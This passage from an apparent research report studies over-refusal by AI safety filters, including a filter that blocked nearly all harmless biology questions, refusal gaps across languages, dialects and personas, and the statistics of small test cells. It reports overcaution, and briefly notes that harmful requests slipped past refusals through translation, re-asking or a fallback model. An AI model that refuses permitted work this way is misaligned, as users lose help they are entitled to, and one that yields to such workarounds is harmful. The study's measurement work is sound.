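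A developer can publish the block rate for each subject, not only the average, without making its filter less effective. The launch announcement gave the 5% figure and said that the safeguards would "sometimes catch harmless requests". A biologist who read that would not have expected the safeguards to block nearly every biology question.

### What changed in August

Anthropic announced the new filter in the same post. It had consulted experts inside and outside the company and rewritten the rules for what the filter should block, describing harmless uses in more detail. It then produced new training data from those rules and retrained the filter. In Anthropic's tests, biology fallbacks fell by about 85%. By then the fallback model was the newer Claude Opus 5.

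Users could now expect far fewer interruptions when they asked about symptoms, lab results or biology coursework, and health professionals could get more help with clinical tasks. But the filter still blocked dual-use work, in which Anthropic includes molecular design as well as virology and toxicology. The company acknowledged that Fable 5 "isn't yet usable for professional biology research and drug development".

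The 85% figure is an average, so it can hide differences between categories of request. If the old filter blocked nearly all biology queries and people kept asking the same questions, the new one still blocked about 15% of them. The block rate may have fallen close to zero for students with textbook questions but hardly changed for virologists. Most biology questions on a general chatbot are probably closer to the students', so blocks could fall by 85% without any improvement for professional researchers.

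Anthropic also checked that the new filter would still "generally trigger" on harmful and dual-use research, but gave no rate. Without one, readers can't tell whether the filter became better at distinguishing harmless requests from harmful ones or just blocked less of both. The retraining suggests the former, since the new rules were about specific harmless uses.

Anthropic's solution for professional researchers is access to Mythos, the version with looser safeguards. *Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2* (2026), a November announcement, invited biomedical research organizations to apply. This makes separate figures even more important, because researchers need to know how often Fable blocks their kind of work to decide whether applying is worthwhile.

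### Claude Fable 5.1

Vals AI tested Fable 5.1 when it came out on September 1, with Opus 5 and Opus 4.8 as fallbacks. Its *Claude Fable 5.1* (2026) again compares the scores with and without the fallbacks.

| Test | Fallback answers counted | Fallbacks scored as failures |
|---|---|---|
| Vals Index | 67.87% | 66.85% |
| Terminal-Bench 2.1 (tasks on a computer's command line) | 85.02% | 79.03% |
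| Legal Research Bench | 55.29% | 54.33% |
| Harvey's Legal Agent Benchmark | 6.67% | 5.83% |
| SRE Bench (keeping online services running) | 22.90% | 10.69% |

The index fell by about one point, but the score on SRE Bench fell by more than half. The fallback models had helped with 195 of the benchmark's 262 tasks, or 74%. A company that wanted Fable 5.1 to maintain its servers would mostly have received help from another model.

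Vals AI's percentages are precise enough to work out how many tasks were completed. On SRE Bench, Fable 5.1 completed 28 of the 67 tasks it handled alone (42%), and the system completed 32 of the 195 that involved a fallback model (16%). On Terminal-Bench, Fable 5.1 completed 211 of 244 tasks alone (86%), and the system completed 16 of 23 with a fallback (70%). These gaps show that a fallback is not always a good substitute for the model the user chose, but they don't measure how much worse the fallback models are, because the fallback tasks may have been harder.

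The problem had been clearest on GPQA Diamond, but Vals AI didn't include that test in this comparison, so its results can't show how much the August update reduced refusals there.

The best way to measure how much the filters lower performance is to run the same model with and without them. paddo reports that Anthropic published such a comparison in September, listing Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, which share one underlying model, in the same benchmark table. Fable scored 5.1 points lower than Mythos on Terminal-Bench, and a footnote attributed the gap to the cybersecurity safeguards.

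Fallbacks also complicate attack success rates. According to paddo, every successful break in Anthropic's attack tests of Fable 5.1 happened on the fallback model. A tester who counted only harmful responses from Fable would have reported no successes, even though an attacker using the product could get them from the fallback model. Those responses therefore belong in the product's attack success rate, with a note of which model produced them.

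### A policy or a mistake?

The near-total refusal of biology questions is evidence of a cautious policy, not of accidental overfitting, because Anthropic knew that most of these questions were harmless and chose to block them anyway. The invented defense that refuses all fiction looks similar, but it refuses because it learned to treat fiction as a sign of harm.

The other fallbacks are harder to classify. Anthropic chose a wide safety margin for Fable 5.1's cybersecurity filters, so it may have accepted many of the fallbacks on SRE Bench in advance. But keeping a website running is ordinary work, and legal research has no obvious connection to hacking or biological weapons. Some of these fallbacks could come from a filter that reacts to technical vocabulary.

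Results by category can't show on their own whether refusals were intended. Fable 5 would have scored the same 55.56% on GPQA Diamond if a badly trained filter had mistaken science questions for weapons research. Readers learned the reason for the biology refusals only because Anthropic explained it two months after launch. But the 5% of sessions, the very low over-refusal rates and the 0.22-point fall in an index could not have shown them that there was anything to explain. To find the cause of the fallbacks on SRE Bench, testers would need matched prompts or a clear statement from Anthropic of what it meant to block.

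## What has fairness research learned from reporting results by group?

Years before anyone measured over-refusal, researchers studying bias in machine learning found that averages can be misleading. They usually address this by testing a system on different groups of people and reporting each group's results separately, which is called disaggregated evaluation.

### Gender Shades

The best-known example is *Gender Shades* (Buolamwini and Gebru, 2018), which tested commercial programs that guess a person's gender from a photograph. The researchers found that about 80% of the people in one existing set of test photographs and 86% in another had lighter skin, so they built a new set from the official portraits of 1,270 members of parliament in Rwanda, Senegal, South Africa, Iceland, Finland and Sweden. These countries have many women in parliament and, between them, a wide range of skin types.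 A dermatologist rated each person's skin on a six-point scale, and the researchers grouped the ratings into lighter and darker.

They tested programs from Microsoft, IBM and the Chinese company Face++. These are the shares of faces that each program misclassified.

| Group | Share of portraits | Microsoft | Face++ | IBM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone | 100% | 6.3% | 10.0% | 12.1% |
| Women | 44.6% | 10.7% | 21.3% | 20.3% |
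| Men | 55.4% | 2.6% | 0.7% | 5.6% |
| Darker skin | 46.4% | 12.9% | 16.5% | 22.4% |
| Lighter skin | 53.6% | 0.7% | 4.7% | 3.2% |
| Women with darker skin | 21.3% | 20.8% | 34.5% | 34.7% |
| Men with darker skin | 25.0% | 6.0% | 0.7% | 12.0% |
| Women with lighter skin | 23.3% | 1.7% | 6.0% | 7.1% |
| Men with lighter skin | 30.3% | 0.0% | 0.8% | 0.3% |

Microsoft's program was 94% accurate overall but got one in five women with darker skin wrong. The problem would have been even harder to see with one of the two existing test sets. The US government had intended that set to be geographically diverse, but only 4.4% of the people in it were women with darker skin. With that mix of people and the same error rates for each group, the program's overall accuracy would have been about 97.8%.

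The portraits from Europe tended to be sharper than those from Africa, so image quality might have explained the gap. To check, Buolamwini and Gebru looked at only the South African portraits, which were of consistently good quality and included many people with darker skin and many with lighter skin. Microsoft's program misclassified 23.8% of the women with darker skin in this group and nobody else. This makes image quality an unlikely explanation, but it doesn't prove that skin color itself caused the errors. The researchers suggest that the programs may have been trained on too few examples of certain facial shapes or ways of presenting gender.

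### Failures at intersections

The Face++ results show how a breakdown by one attribute can mislead. Its error rate was 16.5% for darker skin and 4.7% for lighter skin, but nearly all of its errors on darker skin were on women. It misclassified only 0.7% of men with darker skin, the lowest rate of the four combined groups.

A breakdown by single attributes can also hide a failure. Mitchell, Wu and colleagues (2018), in *Model Cards for Model Reporting*, retell a case that the legal scholar Kimberlé Crenshaw made famous. Emma DeGraffenreid joined a lawsuit accusing General Motors of discriminating against Black women. The judges noted that the company hired many women as secretaries and many Black people for its factories, and the lawsuit failed. But the secretaries were white women and the Black factory workers were men, so neither kind of job was open to a Black woman.

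The same thing can happen with refusals. Suppose that a test of harmless prompts covers 16 topics in seven languages, with the same number of prompts in each of the 112 cells, and that a model refuses every Thai question about medication and nothing else. The refusal rate is 14% for medication, 6% for Thai and 0.9% overall. A tester who looked only at topics and languages separately would see two mildly elevated rates, and might never learn that a Thai speaker can't get an answer about medicines. Reporting combinations as well would reveal the problem, although each further division leaves fewer prompts per cell and makes the rates less certain.

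### Model cards

Mitchell and colleagues proposed the model card to make reporting results by group a routine part of releasing a model. The card is a document of one or two pages that states what the model is for, which factors might affect its performance, and how well it performs across each factor alone and in combination, with confidence intervals where possible. They cite medicine as a precedent, because in 1998 the US Food and Drug Administration required clinical trials to report results by age, race and gender.

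One of the two sample cards in "Model Cards for Model Reporting" describes Perspective API's toxicity classifier, a filter that estimates how likely people are to find a comment toxic. The first version did badly on comments that contained words such as "gay" and "lesbian". The card shows that the fifth version performed more evenly, after the developers had worked on the problem. The test put different identity terms into the same template sentences, some toxic and some not, so it was an early use of something like matched prompts. Real comments would have been less suitable because a disproportionate share of those that mention certain groups are abusive. A classifier trained on them could easily learn to treat the group's name as a sign of abuse, much as a language model may learn to react to the word "kill".

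The term "model card" has been adopted more widely than the practice of breaking down results by group. Google DeepMind's model card for Gemini 3.1 Pro, for example, gives no over-refusal rate. Mitchell and colleagues anticipated this kind of problem when they warned that a card's usefulness depends on the integrity of whoever writes it.

### Groups that nobody labeled

A breakdown can include only the groups that someone has thought to label. *Hidden Stratification Causes Clinically Meaningful Failures in Machine Learning for Medical Imaging* (Oakden-Rayner, Carneiro and colleagues, 2019) examined a program that detects collapsed lungs in chest X-rays. The images had labels for 14 conditions but none for treatment. A radiologist reviewing the program's mistakes noticed that many of the collapsed lungs it had missed had no chest drain, the tube doctors insert to treat the condition.

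The researchers then labeled the drains and scored the program by the chance that it would rank a random X-ray with a collapsed lung above a random one without. The score was 0.87 overall, 0.94 for patients with a drain and 0.77 for those without. Four fifths of the collapsed lungs in the test had a drain, which kept the overall score high. The program was therefore worse at finding untreated cases, which are the ones that can be fatal.

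Reading through a program's mistakes helps only if the reader spots the pattern. Experts can instead list the likely subgroups in advance and label the cases in each. This showed that a program for detecting hip fractures caught 98.1% of them overall but only 90.0% of the subtle ones. However, labeling takes a lot of work and misses any subgroup the experts didn't think of. Oakden-Rayner and colleagues also tried an automatic method, which clustered images by how the network represented them and compared the clusters' error rates. Among images of collapsed lungs, 84% of the low-error cluster had drains, compared with 17% of the high-error cluster, but the method found almost nothing in a set of bone X-rays.

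This is still a problem in medical imaging. *Beyond Metadata* (2026) notes that important failures don't always correspond to the information developers have about their images. *Revealing Hidden Failure Modes in Chest X-ray Classification via Spectral Domain Analysis* (2026) adds that clustering can fail because training teaches a network to ignore irrelevant variation between images. The difference that causes the errors may therefore be missing from the representation used for clustering.

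Suppose a tester labels prompts by topic but not by form. A defense that refuses all fiction might then raise the refusal rate a little in every topic, so no topic would stand out. Reading the refused prompts would quickly reveal the cause, since nearly all of them would involve fiction. Even a tester who has labeled everything should read a sample of the refusals.

### Choices behind a breakdown

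*Designing Disaggregated Evaluations of AI Systems* (Barocas, Guo and colleagues, 2021) describes the decisions involved in breaking down results by group, mostly with examples from systems that analyze faces. Most of these decisions have a close equivalent in refusal tests.

| Choice | Systems that analyze faces | Refusal tests |
|---|---|---|
| Who designs the test | Outsiders are more credible but usually see only inputs and outputs | Outsiders usually can't switch off the filters or see real traffic; developers can, but have a stake in the result |
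| Which component | The identification program never sees a face that the detection program missed | The model never sees a request that the filter blocked |
| Which groups | Race and gender matter most but are hard to assign; glasses are easy to see | Topic, form and language are visible in the prompt; the user's identity usually isn't |
| Which data | Existing photographs, scraped ones, ones from real use, or new ones | Public benchmarks, prompts from the web, logged conversations, or newly written prompts |
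| Which metric | A false match and a missed match harm different people | Over-refusal mostly harms the user; a harmful response can harm anyone |
| What to publish | Full publication lets others check the results but invites misuse of the data | The same, and developers may train on the published prompts |

The choice of data limits what a tester can conclude. Public benchmarks take little work to use but may lack a whole category, as OR-Bench lacks fiction. Logged conversations reflect what users want but may contain few examples of a rare kind of request. Writing new prompts takes the most work, but it lets the tester fill every cell and control how the prompts differ.

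Barocas and colleagues also distinguish exploratory tests, which look for possible gaps, from confirmatory ones, which try to establish that a gap is real. They consider most well-known disaggregated evaluations exploratory. The study of the cyber defense competition is also exploratory, while RefusalBench is closer to confirmatory because it uses matched prompts.

But holding everything else constant can hide differences between groups. Poor light worsens face detection more for people with darker skin, so a test done only in good light would miss the problem. Likewise, a comparison of languages that used only direct questions couldn't show that a model refuses requests for fiction in one of them.

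The way a tester presents a rate also affects how readers judge it. Barocas and colleagues cite a warning from the US standards agency NIST that readers become numb to differences between numbers close to 100%. A fall in benign accuracy from 99% to 98%, for example, doubles the number of harmless requests refused. Similarly, if a model refuses 1% of one group's requests and 10% of another's, the gap is only nine percentage points, but the second group is refused ten times as often.

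### When groups ask for different things

A gap between groups doesn't always mean that the system treats them differently. *Understanding challenges to the interpretation of disaggregated evaluations of algorithmic fairness* (Pfohl, Harris and colleagues, 2025) shows that even the best possible model will generally perform unequally if the groups' data differ.

If a filter blocks every request it estimates is more than 50% likely to be harmful, it will make most of its mistakes on requests near 50%, even if its estimates are as good as the evidence allows. A group that sends many such requests will get more wrong refusals than a group whose requests are nearly all obviously harmless, although the filter applies the same rule to both.

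In an invented example, a company tests a model on 1,000 harmless requests in English and 1,000 in Korean, all taken from real use. Many of its Korean customers work in computer security, so more of the Korean requests are close to what the policy prohibits.

| Harmless requests | English | Korean | Refusal rate in both languages |
|---|---|---|---|
| Far from the policy line | 900 | 600 | 2% |
| Close to the policy line | 100 | 400 | 30% |
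| Overall refusal rate | 4.8% | 13.2% | |

The model refuses Korean requests almost three times as often as English ones overall, but it refuses requests of the same kind at the same rate in both languages.

Pfohl and colleagues recommend controlling for such differences by reweighting. They compare each group's result with what the whole population's result would be if it had that group's mix. Two languages can be compared directly in the same way:

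remaining gap = Korean refusal rate − (0.6 × English rate far from the line + 0.4 × English rate close to it)

In the example, this is 13.2% − (0.6 × 2% + 0.4 × 30%) = 0. If the model refused 40% of the Korean requests close to the line instead of 30%, the Korean rate would rise to 17.2%, and the gap with English would be 12.4 points. The mix of requests would account for 8.4 of those points, and the other 4.0 would be a real difference in treatment.

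The method doesn't always explain a gap. When Pfohl and colleagues applied it to US census data, people's other recorded characteristics explained much of the difference between racial and ethnic groups in how well a model predicted income. Those characteristics generally did not explain the group differences in how well a model predicted public health insurance coverage.

The result also depends on what the tester controls for. If the people who sort the prompts tend to see Korean requests as more suspicious, they will class too many of them as close to the line, and the adjustment will hide the bias it was supposed to measure. A remaining gap of zero also doesn't show that the model is good, since Pfohl and colleagues point out that a poor model can pass the same check. A 30% refusal rate close to the line may be far too high, and in the example it affects mainly Korean users. The company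 should therefore publish both the raw gap and the adjusted one.

### What safety training costs in other languages

Another way to control for the mix is to send the same requests in every language. Yoon, Park and Ritter (2026), in *Who Pays More for Safety?*, translated 300 harmless prompts from XSTest, OR-Bench and its hard subset into Chinese, Vietnamese, Arabic, Korean and Thai. To rule out the possibility that a model is simply worse at Thai than at English, they compared each of four open models with an "unaligned" copy of itself, whose makers had edited the network to remove a pattern that drives refusals. GPT-5-mini judged which of the two responses to each prompt was more helpful.

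The Safety Cost of a language is the probability that the judge prefers the unaligned model's response in that language. The table gives averages over the three benchmarks.

| Model | English | Average of the other five languages | Difference in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 27B | 17.5% | 36.8% | +19.3 |
| Qwen2.5 72B | 28.4% | 39.3% | +10.9 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 50.1% | 50.7% | +0.6 |
| Qwen3 32B | 57.4% | 47.1% | −10.3 |

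The name "Safety Cost" is a little misleading. A score of 50% means the judge has no overall preference, so Gemma's 17.5% means the judge usually preferred the safety-trained model. For Gemma and Qwen2.5, the safety-trained model's advantage was much smaller outside English. Yoon and colleagues conclude that Safety Cost is consistently higher for speakers of other languages, but this clearly holds for only two of the four models.

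They also measured how much safety training reduced harmful responses, and say a language suffers a "double penalty" when it has a smaller reduction and a higher Safety Cost than English. They say this applies to most of the languages, but in their figures it applies to about half of the 20 combinations of model and language. Vietnamese has this double penalty with three of the four models. Llama 3.3, for example, gave unsafe responses to 16.2% of harmful prompts in Vietnamese and 7.9% in English, and its Safety Cost was slightly higher in Vietnamese.

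Counting only refusals would have missed much of the difference between Korean and English. On the standard OR-Bench prompts, Gemma refused 6% in Korean and 1% in English, a gap of five points, while the gap in Safety Cost was 25.5 points. When both the safety-trained and unaligned versions of a model answered, the judge's preference depended mostly on how much usable information each response contained. A safety-trained model can therefore answer a question in Korean, and count as having complied, while leaving out steps or examples that the unaligned version would have given.

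*TukaBench* (2026), a test in African languages, found that models often refused close to half of the harmless prompts, with no clear difference between English and the African languages. But the models gave more irrelevant or incoherent answers in the African languages, and a tester who counts every non-refusal as an answer would score those as successes.

Yoon and colleagues checked several other explanations. On instructions unrelated to safety, the gap between English and the other languages disappeared for Qwen2.5 but was still 6.2 points for Gemma, so perhaps a third of Gemma's gap has some other cause. When they compared only responses of similar length, the gaps shrank by about 30%.

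The study relies heavily on other models. GPT-4o translated the prompts from English, so the Korean or Thai versions may not resemble what people in those countries ask. Native speakers found the Korean and Chinese translations faithful. In English, Korean and Chinese, the judge and one native speaker per language chose the same winner in 88% to 93% of the cases where neither called a tie. The researchers did not check this agreement for Vietnamese, Arabic or Thai.

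### Dialect and stated identity

Refusal rates can also differ between dialects of one language. *Side-by-side Comparison Amplifies Dialect Bias in Language Models* (2026) asked models to judge the writers of tweets in African American English and in standard American English. Llama 3.1 8B refused 42% of the African American English prompts and 39% of the standard American English ones, while two other models refused almost none. After training meant to make Llama fairer, those rates fell to 5.5% and 2.9%. The gap barely changed in percentage points, but the model now refused the African American English prompts almost twice as often as the others. Many of these refusals may have been right, since the model often objected to profiling people.

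Telling a model to take on an identity can have a larger effect. In *No for Some, Yes for Others*, Plaza-del-Arco, Röttger and colleagues (2025) gave 16 open models 15 different personas and three harmless tasks, such as rating how offensive a text is. On the offensiveness task, a persona raised the refusal rate of several models by more than 12 percentage points. On average, the models refused most often as a Black person (14.7%) or a white person (12.3%) and least often as an able-bodied person (4.2%). The rate was high for both racial groups, so mentioning race may matter more than which race is mentioned.

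The choice of model affected refusal rates far more than the persona did. In the offensiveness task, Llama 2 13B refused 87% of the time and the newer Llama 3.2 3B refused 0.1%. Plaza-del-Arco and colleagues conclude that earlier work had overestimated the effect of personas. *Evaluating Chinese Large Language Models* (2025) found that adding a persona often made models refuse less, and that questions about groups defined by race, disability or sexual orientation drew more refusals.

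There is still some evidence of unequal treatment on identical requests. *Dialect vs Demographics* (2026) reports cases in which a model completed a text when the prompt described the user as white or gave no identity, but evaded the same request when the prompt named a marginalized group. To find out how common this is, a tester would need to send many harmless requests, changing only the identity.

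### Should refusal rates be equal?

Many definitions of fairness require equal error rates. Equalized odds, for example, requires a system to have the same false positive rate and the same false negative rate in every group. Applying this requirement to refusal rates across topics would be a mistake.

Suppose that answering a harmful request does harm H, that refusing a harmless one costs the user B, and that a request has a probability p of being harmful. Refusing is the better choice when pH is greater than (1 − p)B, which means when

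p > B / (H + B)

If the harm is 99 times as large as the benefit, as it might be for some questions about viruses, the system should refuse at any probability above 1%. If harm and benefit are equal, it should refuse only above 50%. A system that follows this rule will usually refuse a larger share of harmless requests about viruses than about defamation. Forcing the two rates to match would make it either reckless about viruses or needlessly strict about defamation.

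Equal refusal rates make more sense as a goal across languages, dialects and identities, because instructions for a weapon are about as dangerous in Thai as in English. The rates should be compared on similar requests, as *PowerBench* (2026) argues in its study of bias in refusals. Even then, equal rates are not enough, since a model that refuses every request, harmful or not, also has equal rates.

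Harmful requests need a different standard, because attackers can choose which category their requests fall into. *PowerBench* cites research from 2023 in which GPT-4 refused unsafe requests in English but complied when the researchers translated them into languages with little training data. Over-refusal in Vietnamese mainly hurts people who use Vietnamese, but weak protection in Vietnamese endangers everyone, since any attacker can use a translation program.

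## How many test prompts does each category need?

If a tester divides a test into k equal cells, the margin of error for each cell is about √k times as wide as for the whole test. For example, if a model refuses 75 of 1,500 harmless prompts (5%), its refusal rate on prompts of that kind is probably between 4.0% and 6.2%. Splitting the same prompts into 100 cells leaves 15 in each and makes the margin about ten times as wide.

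Fifteen prompts are enough to reveal a model that refuses a whole category, but a tester needs more than a hundred in each cell to tell a 2% refusal rate from a 10% one.

### Intervals for small cells

A good method for calculating 95% confidence intervals produces a range that contains the true rate in 95% of repeated tests. The usual method adds and subtracts 1.96 standard errors:

p̂ ± 1.96 × √(p̂(1 − p̂) / n)

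where p̂ is the observed rate and n is the number of prompts. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, recommends this approach, and it works well with thousands of prompts. In a small cell it can be badly wrong. If a model refuses all 15 prompts, the standard error is zero, so the interval runs from 100% to 100%, as if 15 prompts had settled the matter. The Wilson interval avoids this:

[p̂ + z²/2n ± z√(p̂(1 − p̂)/n + z²/4n²)] / (1 + z²/n), with z = 1.96

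These are the results for three invented cells.

| Refused | Observed rate | Usual interval | Wilson interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| 15 of 15 | 100% | 100% to 100% | 80% to 100% |
| 11 of 15 | 73% | 51% to 96% | 48% to 89% |
| 0 of 15 | 0% | 0% to 0% | 0% to 20% |

Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025), in *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*, compared such methods on simulated tests with known true rates. With 100 questions, the usual 95% intervals contained the true rate only 92.5% of the time. The bootstrap, which estimates uncertainty by resampling the observed results, also did poorly. Wilson intervals and simple Bayesian intervals worked well even on small tests. Arawjo (2026), in *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results*, also warns against using the bootstrap for tests with fewer than 100 items. Arawjo's software gives no statistics below 15 items, and the invented cells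 barely meet that minimum.

The results in the table are not strong enough to conclude that the model refuses the first category more often than the second. The model refused all 15 prompts in the first category and answered four of the 15 in the second. If both categories had the same refusal rate, all four answers would fall in the same category about 10% of the time (2 × 1,365 / 27,405, by Fisher's exact test), which is above the conventional 5% threshold.

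Bowyer and colleagues note that Fisher's test tends to be too cautious with small samples. Their Bayesian alternative, which starts by treating every refusal rate as equally likely, gives a 98% probability that the first category's rate is higher. So the evidence suggests a real difference but doesn't establish one, especially if the tester picked these two cells out of many because they looked different.

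A large difference can show up even in a category with few prompts. GPT-4 refused 13 of the 25 fictional-privacy questions in XSTest, which gives a Wilson interval of 33% to 70%. That interval is wide, but it is far above the one for the other 225 questions, about 0.5% to 4%.

A cell with no observed failures can still have a true failure rate above zero. If that rate is p, the chance of seeing no failures in n prompts is (1 − p)ⁿ, which falls to 5% when p is about 3/n (the rule of three). A clean result on 100 prompts is therefore still compatible with a failure rate of about 3%. DeepSeek-R1 answered all 35 role-play prompts in XSB, but it could still refuse up to about 9% of such prompts. To support a claim that an attack family succeeds less than 1% of the time, a tester needs to try about 300 goals in that cell without a success, not counting repeat attempts at the same goal.

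### Choosing the size of a cell

The tester can work out the number of prompts in advance from the smallest difference worth detecting. For two cells with different prompts, Miller's sample-size formula reduces to

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)²

where p₁ and p₂ are the two true rates and n is the number of prompts in each cell. The 1.96 limits false alarms to 5%, and the 0.84 gives 80% power, which means an 80% chance of detecting the difference if it exists. For rates of 2% and 10%, n is 7.85 × 0.1096 / 0.0064, or about 135. Fisher's more cautious test would need about 160.

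The last column applies the formula to a test with 16 topics in seven languages, which has 112 cells.

| Rates to tell apart | Prompts per cell | Prompts in 112 cells |
|---|---|---|
| 2% and 5% | 586 | 65,632 |
| 2% and 10% | 135 | 15,120 |
| 2% and 20% | 44 | 4,928 |
| 2% and 30% | 23 | 2,576 |

The formula is only approximate for the smallest cells, but a test of a few thousand prompts can find a language or topic that a model refuses 30% of the time. This is the kind of failure testers are most likely to miss when the average is good. Finding every cell with a 5% refusal rate would take more prompts than most testers could write or check.

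A comparison of two versions of one model needs fewer prompts, because the tester can send both versions the same ones. Some prompts are likely to draw refusals from any version, and this shared variation cancels out when the tester compares results prompt by prompt. If the two versions' scores have equal variance and a correlation of 0.5, pairing halves the number of prompts required. (Miller's worked example puts the saving at a third, but the formula in the same paper gives a half.)

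Adding prompts reduces only the error due to chance, so it doesn't correct for a judge that makes more mistakes in one category than in another.

### Why the worst cell looks too bad

Suppose a model refuses 5% of harmless requests in every category, and a tester sends it 50 harmless prompts in each of 20 categories. By chance, the category with the most refusals will show a refusal rate of about 11% on average. A tester who reported that category as a weakness would be wrong, because the model's true refusal rate is the same in all 20.

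The bias grows as the cells become smaller and more numerous. Each row of this table describes the same model in a test of 1,000 prompts.

| Cells | Prompts per cell | Average worst-cell rate |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1,000 | 5% |
| 20 | 50 | 11% |
| 100 | 10 | 28% |

A developer who reports 100 categories will therefore look much worse than one who reports 20, even if their models are identical. Worst-cell rates are comparable only when the tests have the same cells and the same number of prompts in each.

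Reporting an ordinary 95% confidence interval for the worst cell doesn't solve the problem. In more than half of the 20-cell tests, the worst cell will have at least six refusals. Six of 50 is 12%, with a Wilson interval of 5.6% to 24%, which excludes the true rate of 5%. The 95% guarantee applies only to a cell that the tester chose before seeing the results. If each of 20 independent comparisons has a 5% chance of a false alarm, the chance of at least one is 1 − 0.95²⁰, or 64%.

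The simplest correction, called the Bonferroni correction, divides the 5% by the number of comparisons. With 20 cells, each interval becomes a 99.75% interval, and the interval for six refusals in 50 widens to between 3.8% and 32%. It now includes the true rate, but with a correction this strict, testers will also miss more real failures. Arawjo considers it too conservative when the comparisons share the same prompts, as when testers run several models on one test. Testers who are only screening for problems can instead control the false discovery rate, the expected share of flagged cells that are false alarms.

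A second sample is often the better remedy. The tester writes new prompts for the flagged cell and calculates its rate from those alone. Since the new prompts weren't used to flag the cell, their refusal rate is an unbiased estimate. If the model refuses 10 of 200 new prompts, the interval is 2.7% to 9.0%, and the original 12% was probably mostly luck. This takes 200 prompts, while adding 200 to all 20 cells would take 4,000. The new prompts should come from the same process as the old ones, not from rewording those the model refused.

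### Paraphrases and repeated answers

All of these calculations assume that each prompt provides independent evidence. Suppose that a tester needs 135 prompts for harmless fiction about crime, writes nine, and has a language model paraphrase each one until there are 15 versions. If the model being tested refuses one version, it will probably refuse most of the others. The test then has an effective sample size of

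n / (1 + (m − 1)ρ)

where m is the number of versions of each request and ρ is the correlation between their results. With ρ = 0.5, the 135 prompts are worth about 17 independent ones. With ρ = 1, they are worth nine.

To allow for this, the tester should label every paraphrase, translation and repeated answer with the original request it came from. The simplest analysis averages the results for each request and treats that average as one observation. Miller gives a more general formula, the clustered standard error:

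SE = (1/n) × √(Σ over requests of [Σ over versions of (score − mean score)]²)

The formula adds up the deviations within each request before squaring them, so failures on several versions of the same request increase the standard error more than failures scattered across requests.

The effect can be large. Miller applied the formula to MGSM, which has 250 mathematics questions, each in ten languages. The standard error rose from 0.86 to 1.62 percentage points, so the 2,500 questions gave about as much precision as 700 independent ones. On a reading test with many questions about each passage, the correct standard error was three times the naive one. A refusal test with the same prompts translated into seven languages has the same structure as MGSM.

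With few original requests, even clustered standard errors are too small. In simulations by Bowyer and colleagues, only a Bayesian model with a separate success rate for each cluster produced accurate intervals at every sample size.

Asking the same question repeatedly helps only up to a point. The variance of a measured rate is

(variance between prompts + variance within a prompt / K) / n

for K answers to each of n prompts. In Miller's example, four answers per prompt halve the variance compared with one, but no number of answers could cut it by more than two thirds.

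The benefit of repeated answers also depends on what the rate is meant to describe. NIST's *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models* (2026) distinguishes performance on a fixed set of questions from performance on the larger population of similar questions. By collecting enough repeated answers, a tester can measure performance on the fixed set as precisely as they like. But users won't send the exact prompts in RefusalBench, so a claim about harmless protein design requests in general must also account for the uncertainty from the choice of prompts.

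NIST also recommends separating the variation between prompts from the variation between repeated answers to the same prompt. A model that always refuses the same half of the prompts in a cell has the same 50% refusal rate as one that refuses every prompt half of the time. But with the second model, a user or an attacker can get past a refusal by asking again.

Prompts can also overlap when no one has paraphrased them. *Correcting Prompt Dependence in LLM Benchmarks* (Llewellyn, Thornton and colleagues, 2025) grouped prompts by similarity of meaning, as measured by a language model, and assumed that prompts in one group have the same success rate. On four sets of attacks, treating every prompt as independent overstated the number of independent prompts by a factor of 1.3 to 5.6. One set of attacks had measured success rates of 31% and 21% on two small models. Correcting for overlap changed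 these to 26% and 24%. Using groups labeled by people instead gave 20% and 23%, reversing the order of the two models.

Part of this change comes from giving each group equal weight, so the method alters what the average measures as well as its uncertainty. In a refusal test, testers should also group harmful and harmless prompts separately. "How do I kill a Python process?" and "How do I kill a person?" have similar wording, but grouping them together would mean assuming that the model refuses both equally often.

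### Borrowing evidence from other cells

If a tester can't afford enough prompts for every cell, results from the other cells can help. Partial pooling moves each cell's rate toward the overall average, and moves it further when the cell has few prompts. In one common version, called empirical Bayes, the estimate for a cell is

average + [τ² / (τ² + σ²)] × (cell's observed rate − average)

where σ² is the variance due to chance in that cell and τ² is the variance of the true rates across cells. If the cells differ no more than chance would predict, τ² is close to zero and every estimate is close to the average. This would remove most of the bias from the worst cell in the 20-cell example.

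*A structured regression approach for evaluating model performance across intersectional subgroups* (Herlihy, Truong and colleagues, 2024) presents a method that also uses what the cells have in common and could be applied to refusals.

1. Calculate the observed refusal rate in each cell.
2. Describe each cell by its features. These include its topic, its form and its language, and also an indicator for that exact combination. The tester can add other properties, such as the average length of the prompts.
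3. Estimate how much chance affects each cell. The method pools the variance of individual results across all cells and divides it by the number of prompts in the cell.
4. Fit a linear model that predicts the rates from the features. Cells with less chance variation get more weight, and a penalty (the lasso) pushes the coefficient of each feature toward zero unless the data support it.
5. Choose the strength of the penalty by cross-validation, which means checking how well the model predicts results left out of the fitting. With no penalty, the method returns the observed rates. With a very strong one, it gives every cell the same rate.
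6. Calculate confidence intervals with a special form of the bootstrap, because the penalty biases the estimates and ordinary intervals would be too narrow.

Suppose a test has only five fiction prompts in each of 16 topics. Each cell alone provides little evidence, but the estimate for fiction uses all 80 prompts. If the model refuses fiction requests whatever the topic, this method can detect that and improve the estimate in every fiction cell.

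Herlihy and colleagues tested the method on records of diabetes patients, divided into 32 groups by race, age and gender. They repeatedly drew samples of 5,000 patients, in which nearly half of the groups had fewer than 25 people, and compared the estimates with the rates in the full data. The errors were much smaller than when each group's rate was calculated separately, especially in groups of 25 or fewer. The confidence intervals were up to 20% narrower and still contained the true rate about as often as they should. Empirical Bayes was almost as accurate, but the researchers knew of no standard way to calculate confidence intervals for it.

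They also tried the method on speech recognition, with 4,282 recordings from 105 speakers. When they treated the recordings as independent, race and gender together seemed to affect the error rate beyond their separate effects, but they no longer had evidence for this after averaging each speaker's results. Pooling therefore doesn't remove the need to cluster the data first.

### When pooling hides a real failure

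The calculation that corrects an unlucky cell can also hide a broken one. In another invented test, there are 100 cells of 20 prompts. The model's true refusal rate is 5% in 99 of them, but it refuses 10 of the 20 prompts in the last. With typical chance variation in the other cells, the empirical Bayes estimate for the last cell is

5.5% + 0.46 × (50% − 5.5%) ≈ 26%

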